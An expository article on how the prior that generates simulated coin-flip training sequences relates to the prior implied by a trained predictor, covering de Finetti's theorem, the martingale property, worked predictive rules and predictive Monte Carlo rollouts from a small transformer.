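# The prior that generates training sequences and the prior implied by a trained predictor

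## Two priors: one that makes the data, one read from the predictor

A sequence predictor is a program that takes the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next observation. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before any data are observed. Training a predictor on simulated sequences requires a prior for the simulator. The trained predictor may also imply a prior, which can differ from the simulator's.

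Suppose a simulator picks a number $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips a coin a few hundred times, with probability $\theta$ of heads on each flip. It repeats this many thousands of times, picking a new $\theta$ for each sequence. A neural network is trained on these sequences to predict the probability of heads on the next flip. It is given the flips but not $\theta$. After training, we can generate a new sequence by sampling a first flip from the network's prediction with no input, feeding that flip back in, sampling a second, and continuing for a long time. One such run might come out 37% heads, another 81%. Over many runs, are these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the values of $\theta$ were?

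For this coin, the two priors are very nearly the same. Aswadi, Ma and Wei found this in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) using a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. In other cases, whether the priors match depends on what the predictor learned, and some predictors can't be compared this way because their predictions don't imply a prior.

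### The terms, on the coin

The bias $\theta$ is the latent task, a hidden quantity that the simulator draws once per sequence and holds fixed for all the flips. The prior is the distribution from which the simulator draws $\theta$, here uniform on $[0,1]$. The likelihood is the probability of the data given $\theta$, which is $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$ for a particular sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to give the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ given the flips. After three heads in a row, the posterior density is $4\theta^3$, and the probability that $\theta$ exceeds 1/2 is 15/16.

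The posterior predictive distribution is the probability of the next observation averaged over the posterior. For the coin with a uniform prior the average works out to

$$P(\text{next flip is heads} \mid h \text{ heads in } n \text{ flips}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

so three heads in a row give 4/5. Plugging in the observed frequency would give 1. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, draw the same contrast in general: a plug-in forecast uses one estimate of the parameter, while the Bayesian forecast averages over every value still in play. The full set of such next-observation distributions, one for every possible history, is the predictive rule.

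Training minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what came next. If it gave heads a probability of 4/5, the loss is 0.22 for a head and 1.61 for a tail (in natural logarithms). The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its observations leaves its probability unchanged. Under the uniform prior, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads-tails-heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Exchangeable flips need not be independent. Here, a single head raises the probability that the next flip is heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Fortini and Petrone stress that no flip physically influences another. The flips are dependent in the sense that each one carries information about the rest.

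### Why simulated sequences teach Bayesian prediction

The training data already reflect the posterior predictive distribution, even though nobody computes a posterior during training. In 100,000 simulated sequences, about 25,000 open with three heads, because $\theta^3$ averages 1/4 over a uniform $\theta$, and about 20,000 open with four, because $\theta^4$ averages 1/5. So about 4/5 of the sequences that open with three heads continue with a fourth, matching the probability Bayes' rule gave. A predictor that only matches the next-flip frequencies after each history in its training data will therefore match the posterior predictive distribution without being given a coin's bias.

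Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2021) based their account of meta-learning on this fact in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report first released in May 2019. Meta-learning is training a system across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. They describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered" by Bayes' rule. Aswadi and colleagues adopted the expression and call a transformer trained by log loss on such two-step data a Bayes-filtered transformer.

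The reason log loss leads to the right place is short. Write $P$ for the simulator's law over sequences and $Q$ for the predictor's. The expected log loss is then

$$-\sum_{y} P(y)\log Q(y) \;=\; H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the same for every predictor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the excess log loss, the amount by which the predictor's loss exceeds the lowest achievable on the training distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P$. A predictor with zero excess loss reproduces the simulator's distribution over sequences, and therefore the posterior predictive distribution.

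Ortega and colleagues tried this on coin tosses. They trained a recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells, whose memory state changes with each observation, on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-flip sequences. When they plotted the memory state in two dimensions, the points formed a lattice much like the one theory predicts, with a node for each pair of head and tail counts. Heads-tails and tails-heads therefore ended up in about the same place, which is decent evidence that the network had learned to disregard order. But the evidence is only visual, and they did not test which biases would come out if the network generated flips on its own.

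### From predictions to a prior

A trained predictor outputs only next-flip probabilities. To say that it has a prior, we must show that these probabilities define a probability distribution over whole sequences, and that this distribution implies a distribution over biases.

Getting to whole sequences is a matter of multiplication. If $q$ denotes the predictor's next-step probabilities, then

$$Q(y_1,\dots,y_n) = q(y_1)\,q(y_2\mid y_1)\cdots q(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

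The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to infinite sequences, where exactly one law has the given next-step distributions at every history. The distributions must be given at every history because different priors can make the same prediction at some of them. For example, a uniform prior, a prior certain that the coin is fair, and a prior split evenly between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin all put 1/2 on heads for the first flip. After one head, they put 2/3, 1/2 and 1 on heads for the next. A test that covers too few predictions can therefore miss the difference between priors. Aswadi and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work for comparing networks with Bayesian references by their predictions on chosen prompts, where different posteriors can produce the same predictions.

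What takes us from sequences to biases is de Finetti's theorem. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, published it in a note of 1930 and set it beside his philosophy of probability in *La prévision* (1937). For coin flips it runs as follows. Suppose that an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable under a law $Q$. Then, with probability one, the fraction of heads converges to a limit, which may differ from one run to the next. And there is exactly one distribution $\pi$ on $[0,1]$ such that every sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads has probability

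$$Q(y_{1:n}) = \int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^{n-h}\, d\pi(\theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of that limit. Any infinite exchangeable law over flips is therefore identical to the law of a two-step simulator that draws a bias from $\pi$ and then flips. For observations with more than two values the limit is a whole distribution instead of a single number, and the rest of the statement carries over.

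The theorem lets a rule about observable flips contain a prior over the coin's unobserved bias, because the bias is the limiting fraction of heads. Someone who had the entire infinite sequence would therefore know the bias exactly. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) describe uncertainty about the latent quantity as equivalent to uncertainty about observations that have not arrived yet.

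The theorem also doesn't require that anyone draw a bias. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn with a fixed but unknown share of white balls. Nobody picked the share from a distribution, but if a person judges that the order of the draws carries no information, their probabilities for the draws are the same as if somebody had. Similarly, a trained predictor's code never draws a bias, but its distribution over flips can still be that of a process that does.

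Both conditions of the theorem can fail. The theorem needs infinite sequences. For example, two flips that always differ, with either order equally likely, are exchangeable, but no prior over biases produces them, since every coin has some chance of landing the same way twice. Training, however, covers sequences only up to some length, and Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy beyond this length depends on how well the network generalises.

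Suppose a rule gives heads probability 1/2 on the first flip, and afterwards gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last flip. This rule is not exchangeable, because it assigns 1/9 to heads-heads-tails and 1/18 to heads-tails-heads. It also does not treat the coin as fair, even though the share of heads settles at one half in every run. Fortini and Petrone report an exact test for exchangeability. At every history, the prediction must depend only on how often each outcome has occurred, and the next two observations must have the same joint probability in either order. When both conditions hold, swapping two neighbouring flips leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged, and any reordering can be built from such swaps.

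A trained network will presumably not meet that standard exactly. A weaker requirement, the martingale property, still guarantees that the fraction of heads converges. It requires that a prediction stay the same on average after the predictor observes data it generated itself. With the uniform prior and three heads so far, the predicted probability of heads is 4/5. A head, which has probability 4/5, raises the prediction to 5/6, and a tail, which has probability 1/5, lowers it to 2/3, so the average is still 4/5. A sequence with this property may not be exchangeable, but it approaches exchangeability as it grows longer, and one can sample from the distribution of the limiting fraction of heads.

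### The generating prior and the implied prior

Now the two priors can have proper definitions. Let $\Pi$ be a distribution over latent tasks, and for each task $\theta$ let $P_\theta(y \mid \text{history})$ be the probability of the next observation. The simulator's law is

$$P(y_{1:n}) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1})\, d\Pi(\theta),$$

and $\Pi$ is the generating prior. The trained predictor has its own law $Q$. The implied prior is the distribution, under $Q$, of the latent task that one computes from an infinite sequence, which for the coin is the limiting fraction of heads. It exists only if $Q$ has the required structure, exactly or in the limit. When $Q$ equals $P$ the implied prior equals the generating prior, because each law determines its prior uniquely.

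Sampling the generating prior takes only the simulator's first step, drawing $\theta$. Sampling the implied prior takes a rollout, a sequence that the predictor generates from an empty prompt by repeatedly sampling its own next observation. The fraction of heads in the completed rollout is one draw. Fortini and Petrone describe this procedure for any exchangeable predictive rule, and add that a rollout that starts from observed data gives a draw from the posterior instead. Aswadi and colleagues apply the procedure to transformers and call it predictive Monte Carlo. It takes much more computation than sampling the generating prior, because it requires one evaluation of the network per flip. It is also only approximate, since every rollout has to stop. After 400 flips, the fraction of heads still deviates from its limit with a standard deviation of up to 0.025.

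### Predictor, simulator and world

Such a predictor can give bad answers for two reasons. Ortega and colleagues use "realizable" for two separate assumptions, each of which rules out one of these reasons.

In one use, the word means that the family of functions the network can represent contains the one that minimises the log loss. If it does not, or if training stops short of that function, the predictor departs from the prior that generated its training data. Ortega and colleagues concede that it is "a very strong assumption" that training has found the minimiser. A small excess log loss is only partial evidence that the predictor matches the generating prior, because the expected loss weights each history by how often the simulator produces it, so a network can predict badly after a rare history and barely raise the loss. Anyone who has the simulator can study this gap without real data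 by sampling from both priors and comparing them.

In the other use, the word means that the process generating the data at hand is among the hypotheses the simulator draws from. This concerns the gap between the generating prior and the world, which improving the network cannot close. Coins from a pocket, for example, are very close to fair. After three heads from such a coin, a network whose implied prior is exactly uniform will put 4/5 on a fourth, where something near 1/2 would be right. Further training on the same simulator would only reinforce the 4/5. Because the uniform prior includes fair coins, the network's predictions will still move toward 1/2 over a long sequence of flips. If the simulator drew biases only from between 0.6 and 1, even a perfectly trained network's predictions could not reach 1/2, however long the sequence.

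The two gaps can also offset each other. An undertrained network whose predictions stay too close to 1/2 is a poor copy of the uniform simulator, but it would predict ordinary coins, which are nearly fair, better than a perfect copy would.

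## Coin predictors worked out by hand: the exact condition for a match

A coin predictor has the same prior as its simulator if its excess log loss is zero for sequences of every length. If the predictor is exchangeable, the converse also holds, because equal priors give the same distribution over flips, which makes the excess loss zero.

The proof begins by splitting the loss flip by flip. Write $P_n$ and $Q_n$ for the simulator's and the predictor's distributions over the first $n$ flips. Since log losses add up over a sequence, the excess log loss is a sum with one term per flip:

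$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,Q_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{1:i-1})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{1:i-1})\big)\Big].$$

Each term measures how far the predictor's next-flip distribution is from the correct one, averaged over the histories that the simulator produces. For example, a predictor might always put probability 1/2 on heads for two flips from the uniform simulator. On the first flip, 1/2 is correct, so the term is zero. On the second, the correct probability of repeating the first flip is 2/3, so predicting 1/2 adds 0.057 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss in natural logarithms), which is the total excess over the two flips.

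No term can be negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero, and the predictor gives the correct probability after every history the simulator can produce. For the uniform simulator, this means every finite history. The two laws are then the same by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, as Aswadi and colleagues point out.

Equal laws also imply equal priors. Under an exchangeable law, the probability of $k$ heads in a row is the average of $\theta^k$ over the prior, which is the prior's $k$-th moment, so equal laws have priors with the same moments. *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem* (2019) gives a short argument that priors with the same moments are identical. Such priors give every polynomial in $\theta$ the same average, and since polynomials approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as one likes, they give every continuous function the same average too. For example,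 only the uniform prior gives $k$ heads in a row probability $1/(k+1)$ for every $k$.

Without exchangeability, the priors can match even when the predictions don't. For example, a predictor could assign probability 0.9 to heads on the first flip, then ignore that flip and predict correctly as if the sequence had begun with the second. One flip doesn't affect the limiting fraction of heads, so that fraction is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across rollouts. But on the first flip alone, the predictor's expected log loss is 0.51 nats higher than if it had assigned the correct probability of 0.5.

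### What the ideal takes for granted

Aswadi and colleagues list three conditions for the ideal: a sufficiently expressive network, infinite data and perfect optimisation. The proof also depends on the loss function and the histories the simulator produces.

Limited capacity can change the implied prior drastically. Suppose the simulator draws biases uniformly, but the network can use only the last 20 flips. Its best prediction for the chance of heads is $(h+1)/22$, where $h$ is the number of heads among those 20. Even after 20 heads in a row, this leaves a 1/22 chance of a tail, so a long rollout keeps passing through every pattern of 20 flips. By symmetry, the share of heads in every rollout approaches one half, as it would for a fair coin, even though the network predicts as well as its memory allows.

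On a fixed file of sequences, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the one that memorises the file. Once a history matches only one sequence in the file, this predictor puts probability 1 on that sequence's next flip. Aswadi and colleagues avoid memorisation by drawing a fresh batch at every training step. Even so, there are more than $10^{135}$ possible sequences of 450 flips, so no training run could cover them. The network has to learn that histories with the same counts of heads and tails should get the same prediction.

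Ortega and colleagues assume only that optimisation produces a function that approximates the Bayesian mixture on the most probable sequences. The proof requires a stronger condition, that the two agree after every history.

The loss must be strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Log loss meets this condition, but absolute error does not. If heads has probability 0.8, predicting 0.8 gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while predicting 1 gives 0.2. A coin predictor trained on absolute error would therefore learn to assign probability 1 to the more likely side, and its rollouts would repeat their first flip forever. Squared error is strictly proper for coin flips, but for a continuous response it fits only the mean. A rollout has to sample from a whole distribution, so Aswadi and colleagues trained their regression networks with log loss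 on binned responses.

Finally, the loss constrains predictions only after histories that the simulator can produce, which for a uniform prior over biases excludes nothing.

### From a small excess loss to a bound on the fractions

Real training leaves a small excess loss, and two standard inequalities turn it into a statement about rollouts. Both concern total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between $P_n$ and $Q_n$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)/2}$. The data-processing inequality adds that replacing each sequence by a summary, such as its fraction of heads, can't increase the total variation. So if the excess loss averages $\varepsilon$ nats per flip, the two distributions of the fraction of heads after $n$ flips satisfy

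$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{n\varepsilon/2}.$$

An excess of 0.00001 nats per flip adds up to 0.0045 nats over 450 flips, the rollout length that Aswadi and colleagues used for their coin transformer. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half that total, or about 0.047, so the fractions in the rollouts have nearly the same distribution as those in the simulator's sequences. The bound holds even though the loss averages over the simulator's sequences and the rollouts come from the predictor, because total variation is symmetric.

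A bound of 0.047 is tight enough for broad claims but not for detailed ones. Under the uniform simulator, a sequence of 450 flips has between 180 and 225 heads with probability 46/451, or 0.102. For the predictor's rollouts, the bound allows this probability to be anywhere from about 0.055 to 0.149. In a histogram that should have ten equal bars, one bar could be little more than half its correct height without violating the bound.

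An excess this small is hard to measure by subtracting two losses, because the uniform simulator's entropy is about half a nat per flip, which makes 0.00001 one part in 50,000 of the loss. For a coin, it is better to compute the divergence at each step exactly and average over simulated histories. This is possible because the correct probability after every history is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

The bound concerns fractions after $n$ flips, and getting from those to a prior adds a further error. A proof by Heath and Sudderth, which *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) reproduces, limits the size of this error for exchangeable flips. Using the distribution of the fraction of heads in $N$ flips as the prior changes the probability of any particular sequence of $m$ flips by at most $m(m-1)/(2N)$, which is 0.0067 for three flips and $N=450$. The error arises because picking $m$ of the $N$ flips without replacement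 is slightly different from picking them with replacement. It vanishes as $N$ grows, and *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) recovers de Finetti's theorem by showing that these distributions of fractions converge to the prior.

The error can be stated more directly as a Wasserstein distance on the unit interval, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. After 450 flips, a coin's observed fraction is on average at most 0.024 from its bias. The excess loss adds at most 0.047, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions on the unit interval is never more than their total variation distance. The distribution of the rollouts' fractions is therefore within about 0.071 of the generating prior.

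None of this applies beyond the trained length. A predictor could match the simulator perfectly for all 511 flips of its training sequences and then predict heads with certainty forever. It would have zero excess loss in training and its 450-flip rollouts would be flawless, but the fraction of heads in every infinite rollout would converge to 1. Real networks are unlikely to fail this way, but the training loss doesn't rule it out. A transformer with a fixed context window doesn't define predictions past the end of the window unless someone specifies how to continue. Even if the per-flip excess loss stayed at 0.00001, the bound would reach 1 at 200,000 flips and be uninformative from then on.

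### A sequence of $n$ flips fixes only $n$ moments

A perfect match at length $n$ does not fully determine the prior. By de Finetti's theorem, the probability of any sequence of $n$ flips is the average over the prior of a polynomial of degree $n$ in $\theta$, so it depends only on the prior's first $n$ moments. Any two priors that share those moments give the same probability to every sequence of $n$ flips.

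Two different priors can give every sequence of three flips the same probability. The uniform prior has first three moments 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A simulator that picks one of two coins with equal probability, with biases $1/2 \pm 1/(2\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.211 and 0.789, has the same mean, 1/2, and the same variance, 1/12. Both priors are symmetric about 1/2, so their third moments also agree. Both give three heads probability 1/4, and each sequence with two heads and a tail probability 1/12. They differ at the fourth flip, where four heads have probability 1/5, or 0.200, under the uniform prior and 7/36, or about 0.194, under the two coins.

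A predictor trained only on sequences of three flips would therefore have the same loss whether its implied prior was the uniform prior or the two-coin prior. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.80 under the uniform prior and 0.78 under the two-coin prior. After twenty heads, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.79.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied this limit for real populations, where each of many entities has its own hidden probability and is observed only $t$ times. They note that the observations give information only about the first $t$ moments of the distribution of these probabilities, and show that two distributions can share those moments yet be at least $1/(2t)$ apart in Wasserstein distance. No estimator can therefore guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$, however many entities it uses. The uniform and two-coin priors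 are 0.128 apart by this measure, while for $t=3$ the most distant pairs with matching moments are at least 0.167 apart.

In some cases, as few as two moments determine the entire prior. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins flipped twice each, with about a quarter of the coins giving each of the four possible results, HH, HT, TH and TT. Nearly all the biases must then be close to 1/2, because any spread among them would produce more HH and TT results.

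Their estimator works from the moments and, given enough coins, achieves an error of about $\pi/t$, which would be 0.007 for 450 flips. But the number of coins their guarantee requires grows roughly as $9^t$, which is infeasible for 450 flips. Predictive Monte Carlo instead uses the raw fractions, whose error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$. With 450 flips, a predictor certain that the coin is fair would produce a bell-shaped histogram with a standard deviation of 0.024, even though its prior is a single spike.

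### Four rules

The four predictive rules below are simple enough to check completely. The figures are hand calculations from the formulas, not published results. Each rule initially assigns heads a probability of 1/2, and $h$ is the number of heads in $n$ flips.

| Rule | Probability of heads on the next flip | Exchangeable | Martingale property | Limiting fraction of heads in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
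| Laplace | $(h+1)/(n+2)$ | Yes | Yes | Uniform on $[0,1]$ |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ | Yes | Yes | Beta(1/2, 1/2) |
| Constant-step average | 0.9 × last prediction, plus 0.1 if the last flip was heads | No | Yes | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Laplace shrunk 1% | $0.99\,(h+1)/(n+2)+0.005$ | No | No | Always 1/2 |

**Laplace's rule** is the posterior predictive distribution for the uniform prior, and that prior can be recovered from the predictions alone. The predictions along any sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads and $t$ tails multiply to $h!\,t!/(n+1)!$, because the heads contribute the numerators 1 to $h$, the tails contribute 1 to $t$, and the denominators run from 2 to $n+1$. This product doesn't depend on the order of the flips, so the rule is exchangeable. A run of $k$ heads has probability $1/(k+1)$, which is the $k$-th moment of the uniform distribution. In rollouts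 of any length $n$, each head count from 0 to $n$ has probability exactly $1/(n+1)$, so stopping early hardly distorts the histogram in this case.

**The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule** starts each count at one half, while Laplace's rule starts it at one. Both rules follow from a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) prior, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, this prior gives heads the probability $(\alpha+h)/(\alpha+\beta+n)$. Setting both parameters to 1 gives Laplace's rule, and setting both to 1/2 gives Krichevsky and Trofimov's. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior favours lopsided coins, with 41% of its probability on biases below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) uses this family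 of rules as its running example.

Krichevsky and Trofimov's rule has the wrong prior for data from the uniform simulator, but this barely raises its loss. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it predicts 0.203, and Laplace's rule predicts 0.206. The predictions converge so fast that the excess loss, summed over an infinite sequence, is finite and equals the divergence between the two priors, $\ln\pi-1$, or 0.145 nats. Averaged over 450 flips, that is at most 0.0003 nats per flip, and over a million flips at most 0.00000015. The average falls toward zero as the sequences lengthen, though the implied prior does not change. A low excess loss per flip is therefore evidence for a prior only after it is multiplied by the sequence length. With the full 0.145 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.27 between the two priors, and the true value is 0.21.

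**The constant-step average** moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each new flip. Engineers use such averages to track quantities that change over time. This predictor has the martingale property because, if its current prediction is $p$ and a head arrives with probability $p$, the expected new prediction is $0.9p+0.1p=p$.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) say a predictor has the martingale property if, given the same data, it gives the same distribution to the next observation and to the one $k$ steps ahead, for every $k$. Every exchangeable rule satisfies this, because swapping two future observations doesn't change their joint probability. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, the property also makes the predictions converge along almost every rollout, and each prediction equals the average of the possible limits. Weaker conditions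 can also guarantee convergence, and they matter for TabPFN, a network that makes predictions for tabular data.

But the constant-step average is not exchangeable, because recent flips count for more. It predicts 0.495 after heads-tails and 0.505 after tails-heads, so it fails the half of the exact test for exchangeability that requires these predictions to be equal. It passes the other half, because after any history the next two flips are as likely to come up heads-tails as tails-heads.

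The martingale property means that its predictions must converge. They can converge only to 0 or 1, because at any value in between, each new flip would still move the prediction by an amount that does not shrink. Each limit occurs in half of the rollouts. At this step size, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls by 1% per flip, from 0.25 at the start to 0.0027 after 450 flips. With a step of 0.01, it falls by only 0.01% per flip, and 96% of it remains after 450 flips, so rollouts of that length would not show that the predictions end at 0 or 1.

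If we read the limiting fractions of the constant-step average as a prior, they imply that every coin is two-headed or two-tailed. Someone with that prior would be certain of a second head after seeing the first, and would give two opening heads a probability of 1/2. The constant-step average gives them 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.275. On flips from a coin with bias 0.2, its prediction never settles, but keeps fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The early predictions need not follow from the distribution of limits by Bayes' rule, because the martingale property ensures exchangeability only in the limit.

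**Laplace's rule shrunk 1% toward one half** stands in for a slightly undertrained network. Its predictions depend only on the counts, but it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.08396 and heads-tails-heads 0.08375, so it is not quite exchangeable. After a long record from a coin with bias 0.2, it predicts 0.203, which adds 0.00003 nats per flip to the log loss. Averaged over all biases, the added loss approaches 0.0001 nats per flip, which is higher because the most lopsided coins add more.

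This error determines the limiting fraction of heads in an infinite rollout. When the fraction of heads so far is $f$, the rule produces heads at a rate of about $0.99f+0.005$. This rate is below $f$ when $f>1/2$ and above $f$ when $f<1/2$, so the fraction converges to $1/2$ with probability one. If the implied prior is defined as the distribution of this limit, then the rule's implied prior puts all its probability on a fair coin.

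The convergence is extremely slow, since the expected distance from one half shrinks only as $n^{-0.01}$. Making a rollout ten times longer brings its fraction about 2.3% closer to one half. A useful summary is the standard deviation of the fraction across rollouts, which for Laplace's own rule is 0.289 at both lengths below:

| Flips per rollout | Standard deviation, shrunk rule | Shortfall from Laplace's rule |
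|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.278 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.257 | 11% |

Halving the spread would take about $10^{31}$ flips. With a thousand rollouts of 450 flips, the sampling error on the standard deviation is about 0.004, so someone who tested the spread would find a gap of 2.7 standard errors, but would probably miss it when comparing histograms by eye.

A direct test of the martingale property would reveal the fault sooner, because for a coin it needs no simulation. The next flip has only two possible outcomes, so two further evaluations of the predictor give the average change, or drift, exactly. Fortini and colleagues measured the drift in trained coin transformers this way, without sampling noise. For the shrunk rule, the prediction after one head is 0.6650. Another head would raise it to 0.7475 and a tail would lower it to 0.5000, so the weighted average is 0.6646, a drift of 0.0004 toward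 one half. After 450 flips with 90 heads, the drift is about 0.0000065. Each step's drift shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, but the sum of $1/n$ grows without limit, so the small steps eventually bring every rollout to one half.

For any sequence length someone is likely to run, a uniform prior describes this rule far better than the rule's own limit does. Over 450 flips from the uniform simulator, the rule's total excess loss is at most 0.044 nats, against about 0.14 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which has a genuine prior of its own. The shrunk rule becomes the worse predictor only somewhere beyond 1,500 flips, because its excess loss keeps accumulating while the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's has almost stopped growing.

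## A small transformer trained on coin flips: sampling its implied prior

The four rules above have formulas, so we can find their priors with algebra. A trained network's predictions depend on many thousands of fitted weights, so the practical way to find its implied prior is to have it generate sequences. Aswadi and colleagues did this with a network trained on flips from the uniform simulator, so they knew what its implied prior should be.

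Their transformer has two layers, each with two attention heads (components that combine information from earlier positions in the sequence). They trained it on 12.8 million coins over 100,000 steps. At each step they drew biases for 128 new coins uniformly between 0 and 1, flipped each coin 511 times, and adjusted the weights to lower the log loss.

Aswadi and colleagues then sampled the network's implied prior by predictive Monte Carlo. In each rollout, the network generated 450 flips from an empty prompt, and the fraction of heads was one draw from the prior. For the posterior, the network added 450 flips to an observed prompt, and each draw was the fraction of heads among all the flips, observed and generated. They ran 1,000 rollouts for the prior and 1,000 for each of nine prompts, or 4.5 million network evaluations in total.

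The 1,000 fractions from the empty prompt closely follow Beta(1,1), the uniform distribution. The nine prompts each have 32 flips, from coins with biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The coin with bias 0.2 gave 5 heads and 27 tails. Bayes' rule adds these counts to the parameters of the uniform prior, so the correct posterior is Beta(6,28), with a mean of 0.176. The fractions from that prompt also closely follow this distribution.

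The model can generate rollouts from an empty prompt only because every training sequence began with a start token, a marker that carries no information about the coin. A transformer computes each prediction from the tokens already in its input, so without a start token it could not predict the first flip. Someone would have to supply that flip, and a rollout that starts from a supplied head is a draw from the posterior after one head. Choosing the first flip at random with probability 1/2 would work for the uniform prior, but if the simulator drew its biases from Beta(6,28), the first flip should be heads only 18% of the time. Using probability 1/2 would then raise the average fraction of heads across rollouts from 0.176 to 0.186.

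### Where the method comes from

Fortini and Petrone (2019) developed the method before it was used on transformers, in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, to answer a very similar question. In a mixture model, each observation has its own hidden parameter, and the aim is to learn the distribution of those parameters. The exact Bayesian calculation is slow, so statisticians often use a shortcut called Newton's algorithm, after the statistician Michael Newton. With each new observation, it moves its estimate of the distribution a small step toward the parameter values that would explain that observation, without revising what it inferred from earlier ones. It was not known which prior, if any, would make the shortcut's answers Bayesian.

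Fortini and Petrone treated the algorithm as a predictive rule. They proved that its estimates converge when it runs on data it generates itself, and they took the distribution of the limit as the prior. They had no formula for this distribution, so they generated 1,000 sequences of 10,000 observations each and plotted one feature of the final estimates, the probability that a parameter is below zero. People often use the algorithm to approximate the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions, but the result was quite different from what the Dirichlet process gives. So the approximation had its own prior, and Aswadi and colleagues were testing whether the same could be true of transformers.

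Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turned the simulation into a general method of inference. They argue that a parameter is uncertain only because some data are missing. One can therefore fill in the missing observations from a predictive rule, compute the parameter from the completed data, and repeat. They call this predictive resampling and the resulting distribution the martingale posterior, because the martingale property guarantees that the limits exist. If the predictive rule comes from an ordinary prior and likelihood, the martingale posterior is the ordinary posterior. This follows from Doob's 1949 theorem that the posterior mean, computed on an infinite sequence that the model generates, has the same distribution as a draw from the prior.

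However, a martingale posterior does not require a prior. One example Fong and colleagues discuss is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It draws each new observation at random from all those so far, including the ones it has already drawn. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it gives heads a probability of 5/32, and the fractions of heads in its infinite rollouts follow Beta(5,27). It has a posterior after every non-empty prompt, but with an empty prompt it has nothing to draw from, so it has no implied prior.

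### Rollout length, number of rollouts and the network

A histogram of rollout fractions can differ from the true prior because the rollouts are too short, there are too few of them, or the network's predictions are wrong. For a coin, we can calculate the first two errors exactly by replacing the network with Laplace's rule, the perfect predictor for this simulator.

With an empty prompt, stopping after 450 flips does almost no harm. Laplace's rule is the same process as a Pólya urn that starts with one white and one black ball, where one repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Goldstein and Reinert (2012), in *Stein's method for the Beta distribution and the Pólya-Eggenberger Urn*, bounded the Wasserstein distance between the scaled count of white balls drawn from such an urn and its limiting Beta distribution. The distance shrinks as $1/n$, which *Stein's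 method of exchangeable pairs for the Beta distribution and generalizations* (2014) describes as the best possible rate. For the uniform prior the distance is

$$\frac{2N+1}{6N(N+1)},$$

or 0.0007 for $N=450$ flips. The general bound for any prior was 0.024. The distance here is so much smaller because the errors of individual rollouts largely cancel. Each fraction is still typically about 0.02 from its own limit, but rollouts that end too high and rollouts that end too low replace one another in the histogram.

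Truncation matters more after a prompt. Beta(6,28) has a standard deviation of 0.0644, but the fractions computed from a perfect predictor's completed sequences have a standard deviation of 0.0624. Coin-tossing noise widens the spread, so the fraction among the 450 generated flips alone would have a standard deviation of 0.0668. But the 32 prompt flips are the same in every rollout, and including them multiplies that standard deviation by 450/482. Including them also moves the mean from 0.1765 to 0.1751, toward the prompt's own frequency of 5/32.

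Fong and colleagues also allow using the predictor's last prediction in place of the completed fraction. This corrects the mean exactly but leaves a standard deviation of 0.0621. Bringing the completed fraction's standard deviation within 1% of the truth would take about 1,500 generated flips, but the network was trained on sequences of only 511 flips, so the prompt leaves room for at most 479. None of this is an error if the population is finite. As Fong and colleagues point out, if there will only ever be 482 flips, the fraction among those 482 is the quantity of interest.

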